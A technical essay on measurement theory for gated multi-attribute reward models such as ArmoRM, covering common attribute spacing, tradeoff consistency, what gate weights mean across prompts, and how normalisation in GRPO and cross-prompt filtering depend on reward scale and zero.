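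The gate scores a response wrongly when the response reverses the usual order of the two qualities. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, a question about chemicals might get a useful answer (helpfulness 8, safety 6) and a refusal (helpfulness 1, safety 10). The raters' rule gives the useful answer 6.6 and the refusal 3.7, because helpfulness is the refusal's worst quality and gets the larger weight. The gate keeps its safety weight of 0.7, so it ranks the refusal, at 7.3, above the useful answer, which still gets 6.6.

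## Whether attribute scales carry over between prompts

Additivity within each prompt allows every prompt to have its own value functions. The step from 2 to 3 in helpfulness could then be worth as much as the step from 3 to 4 on a recipe request but only half as much on a maths problem. ArmoRM makes the stronger assumption that only the weights change between prompts. It multiplies the same attribute scores by different weights, so two steps in a score that are equal on one prompt are equal on every other. Muhakim makes the same assumption, since Uğur and colleagues trained its five heads on labelled scores before training the gate that weights them.

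### Common attribute spacing

Let $u_i^x$ be the value function of attribute $i$ on prompt $x$. Attributes have common spacing if a single function $u_i$ serves for all prompts, apart from its unit and zero:

$$u_i^x(a) = w_i(x)\,u_i(a) + b_i(x), \qquad w_i(x) > 0.$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ sets the unit of the attribute's scale, and the constant $b_i(x)$ sets its zero. The constant has no effect on choices within a prompt. Fixed additivity is the special case in which all the weights change by the same factor between prompts.

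In this invented example, helpfulness has four levels and safety can take any value from 1 to 5. Each point of safety is worth 1 on every prompt, and the total is the worth of the helpfulness level plus the worth of the safety score.

| Value of helpfulness level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Short story | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Maths problem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

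On the chemicals question, half a point of safety offsets either helpfulness step, from level 1 to 2 or from level 3 to 4. On the short story, offsetting either step requires a full point. These two prompts have common spacing, since the two steps are equal on each prompt and doubling the first row gives the second.

For the maths problem, one point of safety offsets the step from 1 to 2, but offsetting the step from 3 to 4 takes two points, perhaps because a nearly correct solution is still wrong. Changing the unit and zero point cannot turn either of the other rows into this one.

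A gate can't account for the difference. On the maths problem, a response with helpfulness 1 and safety 3.5 beats one with helpfulness 2 and safety 2, by 3.5 to 3. But a response with helpfulness 4 and safety 2 beats one with helpfulness 3 and safety 3.5, by 6 to 5.5. Raising safety from 2 to 3.5 therefore outweighs raising helpfulness from 1 to 2, but not from 3 to 4. If the gate's helpfulness scale makes those two helpfulness steps equal, as the other prompts require, no choice of weights gets both comparisons right, even though the maths preferences are themselves additive.

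Mellers and her co-authors found this kind of mismatch between ratings and prices of gambles, but in their change-of-process theory they attribute it to a change in the rule for combining the attributes.

### The condition on preferences

Nobody can observe value functions directly, so a usable condition has to refer to ties. Take two helpfulness steps, from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$, and suppose that in context $x$ the safety step from $s$ to $s'$ offsets both:

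$$(b,s) \sim_x (a,s') \quad\text{and}\quad (d,s) \sim_x (c,s').$$

Now find any safety step, from $t$ to $t'$, that offsets the first helpfulness step in context $y$. It must offset the second one too:

$$\text{if } (b,t) \sim_y (a,t'), \text{ then } (d,t) \sim_y (c,t').$$

This follows from common spacing. The two ties in context $x$ make the two helpfulness steps equal under $u_H^x$. Dividing by $w_H(x)$ shows that they are equal under the shared function $u_H$, and multiplying by $w_H(y)$ shows that they are equal in context $y$. The safety steps can have quite different sizes in the two contexts. A parallel condition applies to safety, with helpfulness used to compare the safety steps.

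The condition is a version of tradeoff consistency, which the decision theorist Peter Wakker has used since the 1980s to derive utility differences from choices. *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2004) illustrates the idea with bets on an election. Suppose someone is indifferent between \$310 if candidate A wins and \$200 if A wins plus \$100 if B wins, and also between \$520 if A wins and \$400 if A wins plus \$100 if B wins. Getting \$310 instead of \$200 if A wins makes up for losing the \$100 if B wins, and so does getting \$520 instead of \$400, so the two improvements are equally good. If other bets implied that getting \$315 instead of \$200 was also exactly as good as getting \$520 instead of \$400, the measurements would contradict each other, because \$315 is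 better than \$310.

Wakker (2026), in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions*, writes the condition as four indifferences like those above. Its strength depends on what may change between the two pairs of indifferences. If only the measuring rod changes, the condition is often equivalent to additivity, which for a reward model means additivity within one context. If the context may change as well, the condition gives common attribute spacing. Wakker's full condition also lets the attribute change, which forces all attributes to share one utility function. A shared function is natural for money paid out in different events, but helpfulness and safety have no levels in common, so a gated reward model doesn't need the full condition.

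The closest published theorem comes from health economics. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility independence of multiattribute utility theory is equivalent to standard sequence invariance*, consider people who live for a time $T$ in a constant state of health $Q$. Suppose someone's trade-offs show that the first five years, the next seven and the next ten are all worth the same in good health. Standard sequence invariance requires the same periods to match in poor health: the next seven years must again be worth as much as the first five, and so must the ten after that. Provided that the order of lifespans doesn't depend on health either, this holds exactly when

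$$U(Q,T) = f(Q)\,V(T) + g(Q), \qquad f(Q) > 0.$$

If $Q$ is the prompt and $T$ is the level of an attribute, then $f$ is the weight, $V$ is the shared value function and $g$ is the movable zero. Their theorem concerns choices between uncertain prospects, where the yardstick is a change in the outcome if some event occurs. In a reward model, the yardstick is a step on another attribute, but it plays the same role in the algebra.

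Getting from matching ties to a matching scale takes only a short argument. *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) relies on the key observation that if two continuous scales always agree on which level lies midway between two others, they can differ only in unit and zero. The paper's counterexample has two ways of valuing a gamble with three prizes, both additive. One takes the average prize, and the other averages the square roots of the prizes and squares the result. A sure payment of 4 lies midway between 3 and 5 under the first, but midway between 3 and 5.14 under the second.

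Axiomatizing the Choquet integral, which uses a separate weighted sum for each order of the scores, requires a similar condition within a single context. Timonin's *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2018) requires the order of the steps on an attribute to stay the same whichever region and measuring rod we use. The earlier version for two attributes, *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, uses this condition in a lemma to prove that a value function has the same shape in both regions if it agrees at two points. A second axiom compares steps between attributes, because a Choquet integral depends on which of two unlike qualities is at the higher level. A gate doesn't require that comparison, so common spacing is enough.

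### Which statements about weights mean anything

Even with common spacing, a weight depends on the units of its attribute. The gate weights helpfulness and safety at 0.2 and 0.8 on the chemicals question and at 0.8 and 0.2 on the short story, with both attributes on a scale from 1 to 5. If we restate safety on a scale from 0 to 100, one old point equals 25 new ones, so we must divide the safety weight by 25 to keep every choice the same. On the chemicals question, 0.8 becomes 0.032, and rescaling 0.2 and 0.032 to sum to 1 gives about 0.86 and 0.14.

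| Prompt | Weights with safety from 1 to 5 | Safety weight ÷ helpfulness weight | Weights with safety from 0 to 100 | Safety weight ÷ helpfulness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.2, 0.8 | 4 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Short story | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the chemicals question, safety seems to matter more than helpfulness with the first scale and much less with the second. Both sets of weights rank all responses identically, so these impressions come only from the choice of units.

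The comparison between prompts does have content. The relative weight of safety is 16 times greater on the chemicals question than on the short story, and this is true on either scale, since 4 ÷ 0.25 and 0.16 ÷ 0.01 are both 16. In general, the ratio

$$\frac{v_S(x)/v_H(x)}{v_S(y)/v_H(y)}$$

does not depend on the units, because a change of unit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The same number appears in the two-attribute Choquet model, whose regions have the totals $\phi_1 + k\phi_2$ and $\phi_1 + \lambda k\phi_2$. Restating the second attribute in other units would change $k$ but leave $\lambda$, the ratio between the regions, alone.

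In ArmoRM the weights come from a softmax, so the logarithm of the ratio is the change in $z_S - z_H$ between the two prompts. A developer comparing prompts should look at those changes rather than at single weights. With three or more attributes, even the direction in which a single weight moves can depend on the units. Suppose the weights on safety, helpfulness and correctness are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on one prompt and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on another, so the weight on safety falls. If we restate helpfulness in units ten times as large, its weight grows tenfold on both prompts. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on safety rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

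All this relies on common spacing. In the earlier table with four levels of helpfulness, every helpfulness step is worth twice as much on the short story as on the chemicals question. Going from the chemicals question to the maths problem doubles the step from 1 to 2, leaves the step from 2 to 3 unchanged and quadruples the step from 3 to 4, so no single number describes how much more helpfulness counts on the maths problem.

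### Where ArmoRM's spacing comes from

The spacing between levels on ArmoRM's attribute scales comes from rating forms rather than trade-offs between attributes. Linearly rescaling HelpSteer's 0-to-4 ratings and UltraFeedback's 1-to-10 ratings to a common range left any unequal steps unequal. The safety attribute has only two labels, which contain no information about intermediate steps.

Wang and colleagues used ratings because turning them into choices discards information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. This argument depends only on the order of the ratings, since the interval from 1 to 5 contains the one from 2 to 3 and must be longer on any increasing scale. But the regression also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the order of the ratings can't justify.

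The assumption can affect even the ranking on a single attribute. A head fitted by least squares is trained to predict the average rating. A response that half the raters score 1 and half score 3 has the same average as one that everyone scores 2. If the top category were labeled 5 instead of 3, the first response would average 3 and rank higher.

It also affects the gate's choices. Suppose a prompt gives helpfulness and safety equal weights, and we square every safety score. Scores between 0 and 1 stay in the same order.

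| Responses (helpfulness, safety) | Totals with original safety | Totals with squared safety |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.40) | 0.400 and **0.425** | **0.320** and 0.305 |
| (0.60, 0.80) and (0.35, 1.00) | **0.700** and 0.675 | 0.620 and **0.675** |

On the squared scale, both choices reverse. New weights can't restore both, because the first choice requires the safety weight to be more than 1.25 times the helpfulness weight, and the second requires it to be less than about 0.69 times the helpfulness weight. If the ratings establish only an order, the original and squared scales are equally valid, and the gated model's choices depend on which one the rating form happened to produce.

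### Whether rating points are equal steps

Survey researchers have studied the same problem in questions about happiness and satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates how strongly a person feels from the reporting function, which turns that feeling into a number. One point represents the same difference in feeling everywhere on the scale only if the reporting function is linear.

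Some evidence suggests that people use rating scales roughly linearly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) cites psychophysical experiments in which people's sense of numbers within a bounded range was close to linear, and a study in which satisfaction with jobs, housing and health predicted almost linearly whether people later quit. Direct evidence about the spacing of adjacent categories is scarce, but the paper's new experiments found only mild departures from equal spacing. A rating form with clear labels may therefore be a decent first approximation, and it takes far less work than eliciting trade-offs for 19 attributes.

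Mild departures from equal steps can still matter for a gate. *Measuring the unmeasurable* also reports a re-analysis of more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. Relaxing the equal-step assumption mostly preserved the signs and statistical significance of effects but not their relative sizes, and modest curvature substantially changed the implied trade-offs. If the same holds for judgments of text, ratings probably show reliably that safety counts in favour of a response. They would be a much less reliable guide to the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which a gate weight represents.

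Ratings by language models raise further doubts, and GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings, about 240,000 of ArmoRM's 585,000 examples. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate up to 5,990 social media comments with a ten-question form on hate speech that people had already used. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, in which

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k.$$

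Here $\theta$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\alpha$ is the severity of the rater. The threshold $\tau_k$ marks where answer $k$ becomes as likely as the answer below it. The thresholds don't have to be equally spaced in the model, so we can use the data to check whether they are.

The comments fell in nearly the same order on the scale derived from the language models as on the one derived from people (Spearman correlation 0.916). The spacing of the questions was similar at the mild end, but at the severe end the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart for the language models. The thresholds between answers to these three questions were also out of order. When a threshold lies below the previous one, the answer between them is never the most likely, however hateful the comment. Measuring agreement between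 the models would not have revealed this problem, because agreement was high. On violence, for example, Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.758.

Hate speech is an unusual subject, and raters also had trouble with parts of the rating form. The original dataset's creators merged the five answers about genocide into two because people's thresholds were miscalibrated. A Rasch scale also gets its intervals from how often raters give each answer, not from the trade-offs they would make. It can therefore reveal problems with a rating form, but it doesn't establish the right spacing for a gate.

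The design of the form also matters. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing one feature of the scale given to a language model, such as its number of points, shifted scores by about 0.10 on a common range and moved about 20% of texts into a different category. A uniform shift would be harmless here because it would only move the zero, but the average shift doesn't show whether it was uniform. The result is at least a reason not to assume that a linear conversion makes a scale from 0 to 4 and a scale from 1 to 10 interchangeable. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating ordinal scores as intervals can systematically reverse estimated effects, and collecting more data doesn't help.

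Some developers no longer assume that rating levels are evenly spaced. *WildReward* (2026) presents a reward model trained by ordinal regression on four levels of user feedback. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies ordinal regression to graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Earlier methods gave these grades hand-picked margins, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds at which a difference in reward moves a comparison from one grade to the next. On new data, the predicted grade was within one level of the rater's about 85% of the time.

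A developer could fit each of ArmoRM's heads this way. The spacing would then depend on an assumed curve for the raters' inconsistency, usually the logistic. Perfectly consistent raters would cause a problem. Once a model puts every training example in the right grade, stretching all the rewards and thresholds further always improves the fit, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to limit the stretching. Ordinal regression replaces one untested assumption about spacing with a more flexible one, but it still doesn't use trade-offs between attributes.

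### The same score on different prompts

An equal difference in scores doesn't guarantee an equal difference in the quality being scored. Because ArmoRM's heads also take the prompt as input, a 0.1 rise in the safety score could reflect a small improvement after one prompt and a large one after another. Choices between responses don't change if a head only shifts all its scores for a given prompt by the same amount. But if the head is more sensitive on some prompts, the weights compensate for that, and so they no longer show only how much each attribute matters.

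Suppose the safety head spreads the same real difference in safety over twice as many points on chemicals questions as on short stories. The ratio of 16 between the two prompts would then correspond to a ratio of 32 in real safety. Rescaling changes the ratio only if the factor differs between prompts. Preference data alone can't distinguish a more sensitive head from a rater who cares more about safety, because both affect the choices in the same way. If the head distorts the scale nonlinearly, and does so differently on different prompts, no weight can correct for it.

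Overlapping heads weaken the connection further, because ArmoRM's gate could space helpfulness differently on each prompt by moving weight between its two helpfulness heads, even though the spacing of each score stays fixed. Suppose the UltraFeedback helpfulness score were the square of the HelpSteer helpfulness score. With all the weight on the HelpSteer score, raising that score from 0.2 to 0.4 would be worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 1. With all the weight on the UltraFeedback score, the second increase in the HelpSteer score would be worth three times as much as the first.

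## Comparing total rewards across prompts

Preferences between responses to the same prompt don't justify comparing total rewards across prompts, because they leave each prompt's totals with their own zero and unit. A developer might make such comparisons by keeping the highest-scoring responses in a large dataset or discarding everything below a threshold.

### What preferences leave open

Suppose we replace the total on every prompt with

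$$R'(x,y) = a(x)\,R(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a(x) > 0.$$

For two responses to the same prompt,

$$R'(x,A) - R'(x,B) = a(x)\,\big[R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big].$$

The constant $b(x)$ cancels, and the positive multiplier $a(x)$ can't change the sign of the difference, so the responses stay in the same order. In terms of the uniqueness result for a single prompt, $a(x)$ is the unit that the attributes share and $b(x)$ is the sum of their separate zeros.

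In the earlier example, P and Q scored 2.6 and 3.8 on the chemicals question and 4.4 and 3.2 on the short story. The short story winner had a higher total than the chemicals winner, and the gap was 1.2 on both prompts. If we multiply the chemicals totals by 10, Q still beats P, by 38 to 26, but the chemicals winner now has the higher total and the chemicals gap is ten times as large as the short story gap. We therefore can't use preferences to determine which winner is better or which gap is bigger. We can still use them to determine the ratio between two gaps on the same prompt, because $a(x)$ multiplies both.

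### What choice frequencies add

Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice frequencies also fix $a(x)$. If people choose $A$ over $B$ 88% of the time, the gap between the two responses' scores must be 2, since a gap of 20 would predict near-certainty. The frequencies don't fix $b(x)$, because it again cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves.

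The extra information comes from an assumption about noise. Fang and colleagues describe a standard interpretation in which each response's score gets a random error and the rater picks the response with the higher sum. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread everywhere. If the spread $s(x)$ depended on the prompt, the model would be

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(x,A) - R(x,B)}{s(x)}\right).$$

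Doubling both the gap and the spread $s(x)$ leaves the frequencies unchanged, so they determine only the ratio of the gap to the spread. A developer who wants the gap itself has to assume that $s(x)$ is the same on every prompt.

Information about the size of a reward gap comes from noise in raters' choices, not from conjoint structure. Perfectly consistent raters could satisfy every cancellation condition, but they would always choose the same response, so their choice frequencies would not show how large the gap is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for reward learning in general, where noisy choices can reveal the size of a gap but noiseless comparisons reveal only the order.

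The assumption of equal noise is doubtful. Raters probably agree more about which of two sums is correct than about which of two poems is better, and they may read some answers less carefully. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models limited attention as scaling down the effect of reward differences, and shows that without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and default habits fit the same choices. For example, a rater who skims two long contracts can make the same choices as one who reads them closely and finds little difference.

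The sizes of reward gaps also depend on the curve used to convert choice rates into gaps. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, on which choice rates of 73.1% and 99.3% correspond to gaps of 1 and 5, so the second gap is five times the first. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative that Fang and colleagues list, uses the normal distribution instead, which makes the second gap only about four times the first.

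### How weights that sum to 1 can distort trade-offs

In ArmoRM, this assumption affects the gate weights. Let $d_i$ be the difference between two responses on corrected attribute $i$, and suppose people's choices follow

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,a(x)\sum_i w_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i(x) = 1.$$

Here the $w_i(x)$ are the true trade-offs and $a(x)$ is how decisively people choose on prompt $x$. To reproduce these choices for every possible pair, the gate would need weights $v_i(x) = a(x)\,w_i(x)$, which sum to $a(x)$. But the softmax makes the gate's weights sum to 1, and Wang and colleagues use one $\beta$ for all prompts. The model can match the average decisiveness, but it has no separate parameter for how decisiveness varies between prompts.

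If people are more decisive than $\beta$ implies, the gate can widen the predicted gaps only by moving weight between attributes. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of the comparisons on a prompt are of the first kind, where $A$ is 0.02 better than $B$ on helpfulness and equally safe. The other half are of the second kind, where $A$ is 0.01 better on helpfulness and 0.01 worse on safety. People give both attributes equal weight, so they split evenly on the second kind however decisive they are. With $\beta$ at its starting value of 100, these are the weights that make the choices most probable:

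| $a(x)$ | People choosing A (first kind, second kind) | Fitted weight on helpfulness | Predicted share choosing A (first kind, second kind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62%, 50% | 0.38 | 68%, 44% |
| 1 | 73%, 50% | 0.50 | 73%, 50% |
| 2 | 88%, 50% | 0.68 | 79%, 59% |

When people are twice as decisive, helpfulness seems to count about twice as much as safety, although people still trade the two off one for one. The fitted model also prefers $A$ in the second kind of comparison, where people are indifferent. If the responses in the first kind had differed in safety instead of helpfulness, the model would have given too much weight to safety. A change in gate weights between two prompts may therefore partly reflect how consistently people choose.

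ArmoRM may be able to partly avoid this problem. If the verbosity correction makes the corrected verbosity score zero, any weight on verbosity shrinks the rest of the total without changing the trade-offs among the other attributes. The gate could then put more weight on verbosity for prompts where people are less decisive, provided that training made $\beta$ large enough for the most decisive ones. Overlapping heads with different spreads could also help. It would be more direct to have the gate output a separate positive multiplier for each prompt. That multiplier would account for differences in decisiveness, whether they came from stronger preferences, less noise or more agreement between raters.

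### What different uses of the reward require

Skalse and colleagues offer a useful way to judge whether this freedom matters. A use of the reward is safe if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result. In best-of-$n$ selection, a chatbot writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The result depends only on the order of the responses' scores, which neither $a(x)$ nor $b(x)$ affects.

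Reinforcement learning usually needs more. The standard method raises the average reward but penalises the chatbot for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, times a constant $\kappa$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the policy that is optimal under this objective. If we insert the transformed reward, it becomes

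$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a(x)\,R(x,y) + b(x)}{\kappa}\right).$$

The factor $e^{b(x)/\kappa}$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The multiplier $a(x)$ doesn't cancel. It acts as an inverse temperature, since the effective penalty on the prompt is $\kappa/a(x)$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 1 before multiplying by $a(x)$, and $\kappa = 1$. The better response then gets a probability of 73% if $a(x) = 1$, 95% if $a(x) = 3$, and 58% if $a(x) = 1/3$. A mistake about $a(x)$ therefore keeps the chatbot too close to the reference model on some prompts and makes it optimize reward too strongly on others, even if every ranking is right.

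Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, handles scale differently. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and turns their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{S},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $S$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

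Replacing each $r_i$ with $a(x)\,r_i + b(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by $a(x)$, while $b(x)$ cancels in the numerator, so the advantages stay the same. If we subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, $b(x)$ still cancels, but the advantages scale with $a(x)$. Vojnovic and Yun show that this simpler version has the same reward term as the standard method.

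Dividing by the standard deviation also removes real differences in importance. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same advantages, −1 and 1, as rewards of 0 and 1. In groups of two, only the sign of the difference remains, so a tiny error in the reward model can affect the update as much as a dangerous answer. Larger groups preserve relative gaps within the group. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, as groups grow, GRPO's update approaches the direction of the ordinary policy gradient, divided by the standard deviation. But the standard deviation differs between prompts, so prompts with small reward differences get larger updates than they otherwise would.

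Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the result of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers and finds that the division shifts the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. The size of the shift doesn't change steadily with group size.

The table summarizes which uses depend on $a(x)$ and $b(x)$.

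| Use of the total | Effect of $a(x)$ | Effect of $b(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ on one prompt | none | none |
| KL-regularised training | changes the temperature | none |
| GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation | none | none |
| GRPO, subtracting the group mean only | changes the size of updates | none |
| Comparing two chatbots' average rewards on the same prompts | changes how much each prompt counts | cancels |
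| Keeping the top responses across prompts | changes the selection | changes the selection |

### Normalising each attribute before the sum

Normalising the total can't reorder the responses to a prompt, but normalising each attribute separately can. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of attribute $i$, then

$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{\sigma_i}\,r_i - \text{constant}.$$

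The effective weight is $v_i/\sigma_i$. Suppose a gate gives helpfulness 0.2 and safety 0.8, but in one group of responses the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4. Both effective weights are then 2, even though the gate weighted safety four times as heavily. The result depends on which responses are used to compute the standard deviations. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes them once, before training, from a fixed set of responses, so dividing by them changes the units in the same way for every prompt.

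*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises rewards within each prompt. Its model suggests follow-up edits to people creating images in the Qwen App. For each context the model writes eight lists of suggestions, and up to six rewards score every list on qualities such as appeal to users and diversity. The team standardises each reward over the eight lists, takes a weighted sum and standardises the result over the batch. This prevents a reward with large numbers from dominating the sum, but it also means that a reward contributes nothing only if its eight scores are identical, and that one on which the lists barely differ can count as much as one on which they differ a lot.

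In their ablation, adding this normalisation reduced redundancy in the suggestions from 19.1% to 11.9% and improved the experts' score. The same step introduced weights that changed during training, so the normalisation may not account for all of the improvement.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) standardise over a whole batch. They train image generators on a Bradley-Terry preference score and two checklist scores, one for including what the user requested and one for avoiding unwanted additions. They add the standardised scores with equal weights, then subtract the prompt's group mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The two checklist scores therefore trade off at the same rate on every prompt in the batch where both apply, and differences in $a(x)$ between prompts remain.

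Their system also has a gate that applies the second checklist only if a language model has classified the prompt as calling for strict adherence. With the gate, the trained model beat the original in 64.2% of comparisons, compared with 60.5% when the checklist applied to every prompt. With a different preference model, the figures were 58.1% and 52.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, with a language model as judge, but this tests prompt-dependent weights more directly than ArmoRM's benchmark score does, because the rest of the training setup stayed the same.

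Subtracting the group mean at the end still leaves some influence from $b(x)$ here. The preference score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, so its level on each prompt is arbitrary, and differences between those levels increase the batch's standard deviation. If the score has a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2, the batch's standard deviation is about 2.2. Standardising then gives the preference score less than half the weight it would have if all prompts had the same average.

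The system's veto has a similar problem. When a detector finds a known exploit, such as garbled text that nobody requested, the veto sets any positive preference score to zero. A score is positive when it is above the batch average, so the veto has no effect on a prompt whose preference scores are all below that average, but drops the flawed image to the bottom on this score if they are all above it. Subtracting each prompt's mean from the preference score before applying the veto would prevent this.

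### Selecting responses across prompts

None of these methods makes totals comparable between prompts, which a developer needs in order to filter a dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests how well reward models compare responses to different prompts. It pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores and measures the average human rating of that set. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four rated responses each.

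They also measure how much of the variance in a set of scores lies between prompts. The share is 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score, and about 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different ones. For human ratings, it varies widely by attribute:

| Attribute | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 0.29 |
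| Coherence | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The high share for complexity makes sense, since a question about tax law calls for a more complex answer than a request for a synonym. The share for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 may be low partly because its raters scored both responses to a prompt in succession, which could encourage them to rate one relative to the other. The two datasets also differ in their raters and responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate these causes.

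Differences between prompts account for a much larger share of the variance in reward model scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, that share was −0.01 for human helpfulness ratings, which is zero apart from sampling error, and between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models. It was 0.51 for ArmoRM's helpfulness head and 0.81 for its combined total.

The gate could explain part of that increase. The regression that trains ArmoRM's heads penalises scores that are too high or too low for a whole prompt, but the Bradley-Terry training of the gate doesn't. Suppose responses typically score 0.7 on one attribute and 0.4 on another. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the second to the first raises every total on the prompt by about 0.03. That shift is larger than 0.02, the gap at which one response beats another 88% of the time when $\beta = 100$. But the gate may not be the only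 cause, because the total also includes attributes such as complexity, which vary between prompts even in human ratings.

To find out whether the level of a prompt's scores can be useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in three ways. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third had no target for the average. Everything else was the same. For the larger of two model sizes, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results on 1,123 new prompts were:

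| Target for the prompt's average | Mean rating of the selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% |

Random selection would give 2.85, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.81. The model with no target for the average was the most accurate within prompts but selected worse responses than the model with correct averages. The same pattern held at the smaller model size. Benchmarks like RewardBench, which compare responses only within prompts, would have favoured the wrong model for this task.

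In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the level from existing reward models by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of 12 reference responses. This changes $b(x)$ but not the ranking of responses within a prompt. The mean rating of the selected HelpSteer responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.13 for ArmoRM's helpfulness head. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences. In theory, such training does not constrain $b(x)$, but the trained model still assigns some level to every prompt, and on HelpSteer that level carried useful information about quality.

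The information may not carry over to other data. On HelpSteer, the models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the two averages came from different responses to the same prompt, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.31, and on HelpSteer2 they were close to zero. Fixed thresholds were unreliable too. A cutoff that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

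Better selection hasn't yet led to a better chatbot. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with either the original or the centred scores, and found no difference between the models. They ran the selection tests on ArmoRM's helpfulness head rather than its gated total, so how well the total would select responses across prompts is still unknown.

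## Which prompts count as one context

Additivity within a context requires one set of value functions to reproduce all the preferences in that context. The same preferences can fail this requirement when we treat the prompts as one large context and meet it when we split them into several small ones, so the claim that preferences are additive within a context has no content until we define the contexts.

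### Contexts that are too broad

Take the two prompts from before. The question about household chemicals has weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and the short story has the reverse. Suppose a dataset contains these three comparisons:

| Prompt | Responses (helpfulness, safety) | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1.8 and 1.2 | (1, 2) |
| Household chemicals | (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 2.8 and 2.2 | (2, 3) |
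| Short story | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 2.6 and 1.4 | (3, 1) |

If we treat both prompts as one context, a single pair of value functions has to fit all three choices. The first two require

$$u_H(1) + u_S(2) > u_H(2) + u_S(1), \qquad u_H(2) + u_S(3) > u_H(3) + u_S(2).$$

Adding these and cancelling the shared terms gives $u_H(1) + u_S(3) > u_H(3) + u_S(1)$, so (1, 3) should beat (3, 1), but the third choice is the opposite. The pooled data therefore violate double cancellation, even though the preferences on each prompt are exactly additive. No pair appears under both prompts, so a search for contradictory choices between the same two responses would find nothing.

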